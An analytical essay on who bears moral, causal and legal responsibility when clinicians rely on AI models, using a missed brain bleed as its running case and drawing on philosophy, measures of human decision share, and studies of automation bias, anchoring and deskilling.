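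The same could happen with a head scan. A patient arrives after a fall, and the radiologist sees a faint bright patch that might be blood. The model's output is "no bleed". In the department's records, the model has been right in 69% of such disagreements, as in the earlier worked example, and the radiologist knows of no information that the model lacked. The radiologist signs a report of no bleed. The patient goes home and dies of a bleed that night.

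### Five senses of responsibility

Asking who is responsible for this death combines at least five questions, and the radiologist's position differs from one to the next.

| Sense | Question | The radiologist who followed the model |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | What helped to bring about the death? | The signed report did, and so did the model's output |
| Role responsibility | Whose job was it to guard against missed bleeds? | Interpreting the scan was the radiologist's job, though others had duties too |
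| Answerability | Who is properly open to the demand for reasons? | The radiologist is |
| Blameworthiness | Who was at fault? | It depends on whether following the model was reasonable |
| Liability | Who has a legal duty to compensate or bear a penalty? | It depends on the law, and often on the standard of care |

Only causal responsibility plainly applies to things as well as people, since a storm can cause a death. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, defines moral answerability as being someone whom others can intelligibly ask for the reasons that justified their conduct. An eyewitness could report that the software missed the bleed, but the radiologist owes the family an explanation of why following the software seemed right. Accountability, in the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, quoted in *No One to Blame* (2026), also requires a person to explain and justify their conduct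 to a forum, such as a court or regulator, that can question and judge them, and they may face consequences.

Philosophers usually hold that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. Lang and colleagues add that ignorance or lack of control excuses people only if it wasn't their own fault.

The radiologist had some control, because they could have overruled the model, ordered a repeat scan or kept the patient in for observation. They didn't know the patch was blood and had good evidence that it wasn't, so blame seems out of place. But suppose an earlier scan, one click away, would have shown that the patch was new, and the radiologist never opened it. Their ignorance would then be partly their own doing. The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act that culpably leaves someone less able to know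 what they need to know.

Liability and blame also do not always occur together. A hospital may have to compensate a patient even though nobody there was at fault, and a careless radiologist whose mistake happens to harm nobody is to blame but owes no damages.

### Four readings of "shared"

"Shared responsibility" could mean any of these:

- The radiologist and the model bear responsibility together.
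- The people behind the decision bear it together, including the developer's staff, the hospital's managers and the radiologist.
- The hospital bears it as an organisation.
- People divide the duties to gather, check and weigh the evidence before any harm occurs.

Sharing responsibility with the model itself is the most literal reading and the hardest to defend. The model helped to cause the death, but the family can't find out its reasons for missing the bleed, and blaming it would achieve nothing. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the philosopher Trystan Goetze quotes a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which warned that "a computer can never be held accountable". Goetze argues that we can be confident no computer yet built has the relevant kind of control and knowledge, even without settling exactly what each requires.

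Most philosophers who deny that newer systems are moral agents give similar reasons, which *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) lists: the systems lack consciousness, moral understanding, thoughts that are really about anything, or the ability to act for reasons and not merely in line with them. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies this to large language models. On this account, their words, like those on a road sign, have meaning only because people give it to them. A responsible agent has thoughts of its own and stands by its commitments, whereas a language model draws its next word from a range of probabilities, and Keshet argues that such randomness is not choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that these models' failures in handling morally relevant information count against crediting them with robust moral competence, even when their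 answers seem apt.

Keshet's point about commitments is more persuasive than the appeal to the mechanism, since one could in principle also describe a brain as a system that turns inputs into outputs. A language model attached to the head-scan software could write the family a fluent apology, but the apology would bind nobody unless the hospital stood behind it.

The best argument on the other side is that people hold companies responsible even though a company has no consciousness beyond that of its members, so consciousness may not be necessary for responsibility. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) reports that the philosopher Christian List has compared some AI systems with group agents such as companies and argued that such systems could plausibly bear a form of moral and legal responsibility.

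*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can confer, whole or in part, to solve practical problems. It sets aside the question of what AI systems really are. When a ship's owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies, courts can arrest the ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. Similarly, a court might seize the funds of an AI agent that kept earning money to pay for its servers after its owner died.

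This is a good argument about agents without a traceable owner, the problem the rule about ships was meant to solve. But the head-scan model has a known manufacturer and a hospital that chose to use it, and it has no money of its own. Making it a legal person would add a defendant that couldn't pay and give everyone else another party to blame. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'* reports that Pope Leo XIV raised this danger at the Vatican on 30 October 2026, telling AI experts that legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave those who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". The effect would depend on the law's design, because a law that allowed the seizure of an AI agent's assets while keeping its makers' duties in place would obscure responsibility much less. But a family that wants to know why the patient went home still wouldn't learn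 the reasons from a seizure of assets.

### The people and the organisation

Sharing responsibility among people fits the case much better, because each of them could have acted differently and can explain why they didn't. Who is to blame depends on the details. If the developer knew that the model missed faint bleeds in older patients and left this out of the instructions, the developer is at fault and the radiologist's ignorance is excusable. If the hospital's managers had reports of three similar misses and kept them from the radiologists, the managers are at fault. Both the developer and the managers could be at fault. Sharing responsibility this way runs into what philosophers call the problem of many hands. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, there may be nobody who knew or did enough to deserve blame for the result.

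Treating the hospital as responsible can help with this. One radiologist may know that the model misses faint bleeds, a technician that the latest update changed the cutoff, and a manager that scans taken at night get only one reading. None of them sees the danger, but the hospital could have put the three facts together. It can also do things that no single radiologist can, such as changing the cutoff, requiring another reading or dropping the product. A hospital can therefore meet the conditions of control and knowledge when none of its staff does. Unlike the model, it can also apologise, pay compensation and change its practice, because it consists of people who understand what the family is asking for. However, its responsibility must not be used to excuse individual staff, and a radiologist who ignored an obvious bleed is at fault whatever the hospital's policies were.

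Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the supposed gap in responsibility for AI reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether collectives can be responsible. That seems right about this death, because much the same questions would arise if a faulty scanner had blurred the image.

### Dividing the duties in advance

All of this looks back from a death. People can also share responsibility beforehand, by agreeing who must do what. For the head scan, a division might look like this:

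| Duty | Who holds it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | The emergency doctor and the scanning staff | Passing on how the patient fell, any blood-thinning drugs and any earlier scans |
| Checking the model | The developer and the hospital | Disclosing known weaknesses and testing each update on local patients |
| Weighing the evidence | The radiologist | Deciding what the bright patch and the "no bleed" output mean together |

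The model does some of the work but has no obligation to anyone to do it. Whoever gives it a task has a duty to find out whether it does the task well.

Suppose the radiologist assumed the software compared each scan with earlier ones, while its developer assumed radiologists did. Then nobody had the job of noticing that the bright patch was new. Danaher cites a European Commission report that calls this an "obligation gap", in which nobody has the duty to make sure that a machine avoids harm. A department that wrote down its duties could find such a gap before the patient arrived.

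This is the most defensible meaning of "shared cognitive responsibility". Under it, people know what to do while they can still prevent the harm, and the model doesn't have to be a moral agent. But people must be able to carry out their duties. A radiologist can't do so if the hospital expects a careful check of every "no bleed" output but allows only one minute for each scan.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

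A division of duties doesn't settle what to say when everyone did their part. In the original case the developer may have tested the model properly, the hospital may have monitored it, and the radiologist had good reason to follow it. If someone still seems to owe an answer, though nobody meets the conditions for being responsible, there is a responsibility gap. The term comes from Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues as follows:

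1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what a machine does unless they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from its specification.
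3. With a learning machine, the programmer no longer writes the rules that produce its behaviour. Those rules come from training and, if the machine keeps learning in use, from the people and places it encounters.
4. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned from its internal numbers. People can only test it, and a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors.
5. Neither the programmer nor the operator can therefore predict or prevent a particular harmful output, so it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for it.
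6. Society is unwilling to give up such machines, so the gap will widen unless moral practice and the law change.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Another is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its makers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it raises more false alarms. He thinks that nobody can justly hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm if the program's limitations were known beforehand.

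The radiologist's case differs from these. In a footnote, Matthias sets aside the possibility that a human expert checks every diagnosis and takes responsibility for it. He was thinking of remote areas without an experienced pathologist and assumed that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. Hospitals now use such models alongside experts every day. The part of his argument about learning also doesn't apply to a model whose settings stay fixed between updates, because it doesn't learn in use.

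Unpredictable errors also don't imply that no one is responsible. A hospital that knows a product misses one bleed in ten can't predict which patients' bleeds will be missed, but it can decide how many patients depend on the product alone. It can therefore be responsible for accepting that risk. Matthias rejects statistical knowledge as an answer because it doesn't rule out error, but surgeons can't rule out error either, and they are still responsible for deciding to operate.

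Even so, an expert's presence may not close the gap. Matthias also argues that people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do. If the model is better than the radiologist at telling blood from harmless bright spots, being able to overrule it gives the radiologist little control over its mistakes. According to The Irish Times (2023), Matthias later came to think that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

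### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts the replies to Matthias by whether they doubt that responsibility gaps exist, accept them without much concern, or regard them as a real problem. One doubter, Daniel Tigard, whom Danaher discusses, argues that there is no gap to fill. On his view, a person bears responsibility if it traces back to them, and if it traces back to nobody, it was a mistake to demand that someone bear it. This works for blame, but a family can reasonably expect an explanation and help with their losses even if nobody was at fault.

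Lang and colleagues think that models whose workings nobody can follow do create gaps, even when a doctor makes the final decision. They identify four things that patients are normally owed and that doctors may be unable to provide:

- anticipating which patients the model will fail
- explaining how it reached its answer
- accounting for the harm afterwards
- preventing the same error in future

They reason that if nobody can do these things, nobody has a duty to do them, because a duty must be possible to fulfil.

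Their solution is "shared responsibilization", in which people voluntarily take responsibility for things that are not their fault. Doctors and hospitals would take responsibility for explaining the model's answers and accounting for harm, and developers and their companies for anticipating and correcting errors. The radiologist would tell the family that relying on a technology that is rarely wrong had led to grave harm, and would apologise. The hospital might help with the family's financial losses, and the developer would study the error and try to improve the model.

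Lang and colleagues argue that blameless people should do this because everyone involved chose to use the model knowing it would sometimes fail for reasons nobody could trace. Refusing to use it would not have spared patients harm, because they would then have suffered from ordinary human error. Lang and colleagues borrow the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation", a situation in which someone must either go beyond the call of duty or do something wrong for which nobody could blame them.

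The practical division is sensible, and Goetze reaches a similar conclusion by comparing developers and users with parents. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, people expect the parents to apologise and put things right even if they couldn't have prevented it. Likewise, a model's behaviour is closely connected to the professional roles of the people who build and use it.

The argument that the gaps exist is weaker. Lang and colleagues write that nobody can determine why such a model misread a scan or instruct it not to misread similar ones, yet they ask developers to use its errors to improve it. A hospital with good records could also learn that the model often misses faint bleeds and have radiologists read those scans twice. People can do these things, so doing them can be an ordinary duty rather than an act of heroism. A family is also in a weak position if it depends on the goodwill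 of people who fear that an apology will lead to a lawsuit. Lang and colleagues reply that a tool that reduces errors should leave doctors with fewer errors to be liable for. This may be true of doctors in general, but it won't reassure a doctor who has to apologise for a particular error.

### An abundance of people who must answer

Kiener denies that responsibility is missing. He argues that a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this strict answerability because the person need not have been at fault. It differs from strict liability in law, under which a person who took every care may still have to pay or face punishment. Someone who is strictly answerable can avoid blame by showing that they took care, but they still owe an explanation.

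Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. If the driver told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them by disrespecting them. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, even if they already know that he did. Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today as planned should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise.

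On this view, the radiologist, the developer's engineers and testers, and the hospital's managers are all answerable, provided that each contributed to the death and had a duty to guard against missed bleeds. But the family can't question dozens of people, and singling out one would be arbitrary and unfair. Kiener suggests that a person who volunteers to answer gives others permission to hold them answerable, which removes the unfairness. A hospital could build on this by naming someone in advance to meet families and collect the others' accounts.

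Kiener's account explains why the radiologist owes the family something even though following the model was reasonable. He doesn't claim to prove it conclusively, and most philosophers don't count strict answerability as moral responsibility. David Shoemaker, for instance, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, so on his view the lorry driver isn't answerable. This disagreement clearly fits Oimann and Tollon's (2024) observation that disputes about responsibility gaps map onto older disputes about what responsibility is.

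Someone who thinks the family is entitled to blame a person will still see a gap. Kiener challenges them to explain why blame is needed once everyone has answered and no fault has been found. That is hard to do for this death, because blaming a faultless radiologist would be unjust, and patients also die without anyone being at fault in hospitals that use no AI. But the question of compensation remains, since explanations don't replace a lost income.

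### Gaps worth having

Danaher argues that responsibility gaps can be welcome in tragic choices, where moral demands conflict and every option leaves something wrong. A doctor with two dying patients, for example, may have the time and equipment to save only one. People cope by convincing themselves that there was no real conflict, by handing the choice to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Handing it to another person moves the distress to them. A machine feels no distress, so giving it the choice could spare everyone, but only if nobody then traces responsibility back to a human.

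Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral judgements. He also considers Ezio Di Nucci's objection that hospital managers who let a machine allocate resources are as responsible for the result as if they had done it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be fully justified even when no way of resolving the underlying conflict would be. He adds that people who face impossible choices already receive too much blame.

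This argument doesn't cover the missed bleed, because whether there was blood in the patient's skull is a question of fact. It applies more closely to the model's ordering of the worklist, because on a night with more urgent scans than one radiologist can read, putting one patient first makes another wait. Danaher gives a good reason to spare the radiologist guilt about each patient who waited. But somebody at the hospital accepted the rule the model uses to rank patients, and the patients can fairly ask the hospital to defend it.

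### Is responsibility a fixed sum?

Some of the worry about responsibility gaps assumes that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to divide. Goetze fears that, in a large organisation, each person may end up with only a small percentage. Lang and colleagues argue that the radiologist shouldn't receive full blame because the decision was a collaboration with the model. On this assumption, if the model can't bear its share of the blame, nobody does.

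The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, whom Kiener quotes, rejects this picture because someone can be fully responsible for something without being solely responsible for it. Suppose the developer had warned a hospital manager that the latest update missed faint bleeds, but the manager forgot to pass this on, and the radiologist neglected to open the earlier scan that would have shown the patch was new. Either of them could have prevented the death. The manager can't claim to be only half to blame on the grounds that the radiologist should have caught the bleed, because failing to pass on the warning would have been just as bad if nobody else had been careless. The same reasoning applies to the radiologist, so both can be fully to blame.

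Kiener reaches a similar result from a principle he takes from Alex Kaiserman, that a person's degree of responsibility depends only on facts about the person, the outcome and the relation between them. Adding another careless person doesn't change these facts unless it changes what the first person did, knew or caused. Sara Bernstein, however, holds that responsibility is proportional to a person's causal contribution. But as Kiener points out, partly causing a death is different from causing part of a death, since a death can't be divided among the people who caused it.

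The size of each contribution also depends on what it means to cause something. If it means making a difference, the manager and the radiologist each made all the difference, because the patient would have lived if either had acted properly. If instead either failure would have been enough to kill the patient, neither made a difference on its own, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody was responsible. Bernstein shows that a theory of causation based on the transfer of energy can rank such cases the other way round. Kiener concludes that degrees of responsibility may affect the strength of someone's duty to answer, but not whether they have one.

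Likewise, the model can reduce the radiologist's blame by changing what the radiologist had reason to believe, as it did in the original case, but not by absorbing some of the blame. It is a much weaker excuse for a radiologist who left the earlier scan unopened. When the model does excuse the radiologist, the blame removed doesn't pass to someone else. A figure for how much of a decision came from a person therefore can't show by itself how much blame that person deserves.

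Compensation is a fixed sum. Suppose the death costs the family €600,000 in lost income. The manager and the radiologist may each be fully to blame, but the family shouldn't receive €600,000 from both. If one side pays €400,000, the other owes only €200,000, so someone has to decide how to divide the total. A model has no money, so assigning it a quarter of the compensation would leave the family €150,000 short unless its owner, its maker or an insurer had to pay that share.

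## How much of the decision is still the person's

Suppose a radiologist signs every head-scan report and always follows the model. Anyone who knew the model's output could have predicted the reports, so the radiologist contributes nothing to them by a measure based on information. But the radiologist is still responsible for every missed bleed if the test is whether he or she had the power to write something else, which was true each time.

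### A measure based on information

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the person's share of a decision using entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. In general,

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each possible outcome and the sum covers all of them. When the person has the final word, their share is

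share = H(*Z* given *Y*) / H(*Z*).

Here *Z* is the final decision and *Y* is the model's output. H(*Z*) is the total uncertainty about the decision, and H(*Z* given *Y*) is the average uncertainty left for someone who has seen the output. The share is 0 if the output completely determines the decision and 1 if the decision is unrelated to the output.

Suppose a model flags half of a set of scans, and a radiologist reports the opposite of the model's output for a random 5% of them. Half of the final reports are still positive, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who has seen the model's output can predict the report with 95% confidence, which leaves 0.286 bits. The radiologist's share is therefore about 29%.

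These overrides reflect no knowledge. The table shows how the person's share of the decision and the accuracy vary across several ways of deciding, assuming the model is right 90% of the time.

| How the radiologist decides | Radiologist's share | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 0% | 90% |
| Reverses 5% of outputs at random | 29% | 86% |
| Tosses a coin | 100% | 50% |
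| Reverses every output | 0% | 10% |

A radiologist who studied every scan carefully and agreed with the model each time would also have a share of 0%. The formula measures how unpredictable the person's decisions are to someone who knows the model's output, whether that unpredictability comes from the person's knowledge or from random variation.

The share also depends on how often the model flags a scan. If it flags only one scan in 20 and the radiologist again reverses 5% of outputs at random, the share rises to 63%, because half of the positive reports now come from random reversals. So two departments with different patients can't compare their radiologists' shares directly.

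Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility, which they distinguish from moral and legal responsibility. Their main example is a weapon that picks out targets under an operator's supervision. They assume the operator knows how good the machine is and uses its output in the best possible way, which rules out random overrides. The operator's share of causal responsibility then falls as the machine improves and rises as the operator improves. It is below 20% once the machine's *d′*, a standard measure of how well it tells targets from harmless objects, is more than twice the operator's. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, because someone with a major formal role may have very little influence on the outcome.

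A person's influence depends on whether they weigh errors the way the machine's designers do, as well as on accuracy. In one calculation, the machine scores three times as high as the operator on the accuracy scale. The operator's share is under 10% if the operator and the designers weigh the two kinds of error the same way, but 40% to 50% if they weigh them very differently. An operator who thinks a wrongful attack is far worse than a missed target has good reason to overrule an accurate machine whose designers disagreed.

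In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested 60 students and found that people do not use machines in the best possible way. Each student played a factory inspector judging whether a rectangle came from a group of long or short ones, and a red or green light showed a system's verdict. The two groups overlapped more for some students, who could be right only about 69% of the time alone, than for others, who could reach 87%. Every student worked with both a weak system, which was right about 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87% of the time.

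| Student | System | Best possible use: student's share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The large discrepancy is in the second row. Weak students with a strong system kept almost four times the share of the decision they should have. They did worse than the system would have done alone, with the equivalent of about 84% correct answers instead of 87%. A large human share can therefore indicate a problem, and a hospital that calculated this share would also need to know how often the overrides were right.

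### A test based on power

Under the counterfactual test in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), a person is responsible for a bad outcome if they had an option that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. There is a responsibility gap if the outcome happens and nobody had such an option, and diffusion of responsibility if more than one person had one. The test derives from the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt named and argued against in 1969.

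A department's rules can decide which of these occurs. Suppose two radiologists read a scan one after the other, both miss the bleed, and the patient goes home. If either could have kept the patient in hospital by asking, both are responsible, so there is diffusion. But suppose the department keeps patients in only when both radiologists ask. The first radiologist couldn't have guaranteed that the patient would stay, because the second might not have asked. The second couldn't have kept the patient in either, because the first hadn't asked. Neither is responsible under the test, although they made the same mistake as before.

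Jiang and Naumov find this kind of gap in American clemency procedures. In many states a prisoner escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support clemency. When the board refuses, neither body could have guaranteed that the prisoner would live, and changing the order in which they decide doesn't remove the gap.

In other cases the order matters a lot. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition whose rules require a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. If they choose separately and turn up in red, white and blue, none of them could have guaranteed a match, so there is a gap. If Ann chooses first and the men then choose in turn, either man could have matched her, so there is diffusion. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. A hospital could likewise have one person decide last, after seeing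 everyone else's findings. It can check a short chain of decisions by writing out the possibilities, but Jiang and Naumov prove that long chains are very hard to check in general.

The test is weak because it covers only whether a person could have changed the outcome, and leaves out what it was reasonable to do or possible to know. In the paper's opening story, a co-author's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry too heavy to stop smashed into his car. By the test, only the uncle was responsible, because he could have driven on and the lorry driver could not have avoided the crash. Yet few people would blame him for braking. Similarly, a radiologist with the final say counts as responsible under the test even when nothing on the scan suggested a bleed.

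Diffusion of responsibility is dangerous because each person can leave the checking to the other. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring with AI, applies this idea to machines. People who share a task with an automated system may feel less responsible for it, which is one possible cause of automation bias.

### The control problem

A person can have the power to overrule a model and still have almost no control over the result. People who supervise a reliable machine tend to become complacent, rely on it too heavily or lose confidence in their own judgement. Philosophers who study machine learning call this the control problem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified several causes in her classic 1983 account. Supervisors often can't follow what the machine is doing, especially if it was installed because it decides better or faster than they can. Even highly motivated people can't stay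 alert for a rare event for much more than half an hour. Skills also fade when people stop using them. Later researchers added that each correct answer makes the next check seem less necessary.

Checking an algorithm's work can be dull. In the Stockholm study of head scans, the best product left 3,704 scans unflagged, and 17 of them showed bleeding. A radiologist who read them all would find one missed bleed in about every 218 scans, or one every 11 hours at three minutes a scan. If the product missed half as many, the radiologist would find one about every 22 hours.

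On this account, the most dangerous machine is one reliable enough to make people complacent but still wrong often enough to do harm. People stay alert when a machine makes frequent mistakes, and their complacency does little harm when it makes almost none. An organisation can respond in three ways. It can use a tool that has information people lack but is so plainly imperfect that nobody will trust it blindly. It can divide the task so that people have their own parts to do and the machine handles only what it does extremely well. Or it can wait until the machine makes far fewer errors than a skilled expert.

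Most of the evidence comes from aviation, shipping, driving and industrial plants, where a supervisor watches a continuous process. Radiologists have one advantage over these supervisors, because they have to read each scan for other problems anyway. But research on complacency suggests that people neglect the automated part of their work when other tasks compete for attention. A busy radiologist might look carefully for strokes and fractures and leave the bleeding to the software. The advice to wait for a superior machine is also incomplete, because a model that beats experts on average may still do poorly with a recognisable group of patients, such as those who have had brain surgery, and somebody has to remain able to notice when it does.

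Accepting responsibility does not seem to be enough to keep people alert. In studies of self-driving cars described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough to take over. Participants generally accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take control in an emergency. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that others may blame drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided.

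### Anchoring

A model can also influence people who do check its answers, because people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen. This tendency is called anchoring. Two online experiments tested how people respond to COMPAS, software that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime.

The first experiment had 225 participants, each of whom judged 40 real defendants from Florida. Those who saw only a description of the defendant correctly predicted whether the defendant would reoffend in 54.2% of cases. Those who also saw the COMPAS score were right in 51.0%, and those who saw the score with a warning about possible racial bias were right in 53.5%. The warning used wording recommended by Wisconsin's Supreme Court. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. COMPAS itself was right in 65.0% of cases, but seeing its score did not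 measurably improve the participants' predictions.

In the second experiment, the researchers lowered each defendant's score by up to three points on a ten-point scale for one group of participants and raised it by up to three for another. The participants' own risk ratings for the same defendants averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second.

It was reasonable for participants to move towards the score, because COMPAS was more accurate than they were and they had no reason to think that anyone had tampered with it. But the experiment does show that their review offered little protection against a wrong score. Experiments using numbers that carry no information give better evidence of bias. The psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had judges roll loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Judges who rolled a high number gave eight months on average,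 compared with five for those who rolled a low one.

The participants were paid online, not judges, and their ratings didn't decide whether anyone went to prison. But the dice experiment gives reason to doubt that legal training removes the effect. A court that wants an independent check on a risk score should be wary of getting it from someone who has already seen the score.

### Fewer options, less responsibility

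Some systems limit what the person can do. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied the effect of this with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flights in which something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. In the first nine flights it never greyed out the correct action. In the last flight every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

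People with only one option, and so no meaningful choice, felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups, but they decided more accurately and faster. Faas and colleagues found no significant difference in felt responsibility, accuracy or speed between the groups with two, four and six options. Cutting the options from six to two therefore caused no detectable loss of felt responsibility, but it also brought no detectable gain in safety.

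Participants in every group could still refuse to act, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Refusing would not have rescued the drone. Faas and colleagues call this kind of alternative a pseudo-choice and warn that designers might add pseudo-choices to make supervisors feel responsible.

The last flight suggests that this could work. Every action ended in a crash, so no participant could have prevented it, and by the counterfactual test nobody was responsible. Yet participants given several buttons felt more responsible than those given one. They presumably didn't know that every button would fail. People's feeling of responsibility is therefore a poor guide to how much control they had.

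The paper is inconsistent about whether participants also changed their view of the AI. According to its abstract, judgements about the responsibility of the AI and its developer did not differ between the groups. The results section also shows no difference for the developer, but it shows a significant difference for the AI between people with one option and people with six. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether people shift responsibility to a machine that restricts them. It was also a simulation with no real harm, and probably few participants had any experience with drones.

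### Loss of skill

People who can no longer do a task without a model gain little from the power to overrule it. The best-known evidence that this happens to doctors comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

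*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the system on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

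This was a comparison over time and not an experiment, so something else may have changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists trends over time, seasonal variation and a different mix of patients as possibilities. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

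If the effect is real, the harm depends on how often doctors work without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite pooled trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If a clinic gained 8.1 points with the system on and lost 6.0 with it off, it would need to use the system in more than about 43% of examinations to raise its overall detection rate. The true threshold may be higher, because in trials where the same doctors work both with and without AI, a decline in their unaided work would make the AI look more helpful than it is.

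A later study found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Pedersen and colleagues | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
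|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Neither group's detection rate after it stopped using AI differed significantly from its rate before it started. A modest loss is still possible, since the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp could have been anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher than before.

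The two studies are less contradictory than they look. When the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once the AI is gone. They also mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on, which would fit a change in how doctors look more than a loss of ability. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Polish study also counted small adenomas, which the Norwegian study counted only if the doctor also found something larger. A third study, by Okumura and co-authors, found that unaided detection did not decline over three years, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over such a long period anyway.

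*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another 2026 review, calls the evidence inconsistent, which seems fair. The Polish study is more relevant to a hospital that plans to keep its AI running, because it tested doctors during continued use. It also casts doubt on whether regular days without AI would keep doctors in practice, since the Polish doctors had such days and their detection rate still fell.

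### What would make control real

Several changes might give people more control than a signature at the end. The evidence for them is uneven.

One option is to have the person judge the case before seeing the model's output. The dice and COMPAS experiments offer indirect support for this, since people can't anchor on a number they haven't seen. Judging first also leaves a record of the person's unaided judgement, which a hospital could use to separate useful contributions from the random overrides that inflate the information-based share. But people can also anchor on their own first answer, as the physicians in the rare-disease study may have done, and the knee radiologists who judged first were still wrong more often than right when they overruled their model. Budzyń and colleagues' ideas for future research on loss of skill include techniques that force people to think before they accept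 an answer.

The person also needs real power to override. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish arrangements by how much the person can affect the result. In "trivial monitoring" the person can only accept the machine's result or stop it, like a driver who can take a suggested route or ignore it. In "endpoint action" the machine does its work and then the person makes the final choice, for instance between a fast route and a cheap one. In "involved interaction" the person and the machine exchange questions and answers, and the person can change the result at many points. Chiodo and colleagues expect involved interaction to be safest because people can catch problems before the end, but accept that it makes the process less predictable.

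That argument rests on the structure of the systems, not on experiments. It doesn't need an experiment to justify it, because under the counterfactual test the power to override is part of what control means. But that power doesn't necessarily improve decisions. In the drone study, people with more options were less accurate than people with one, and in the rectangle experiment, the weaker students used their freedom to overrule a system that was better than they were. People also need permission to use their power. Douer and Meyer describe a "double bind" in which an operator has the duty to prevent harm but lacks the authority to act. A radiologist who is formally allowed to overrule the model but faces an inquiry each time is close to that position.

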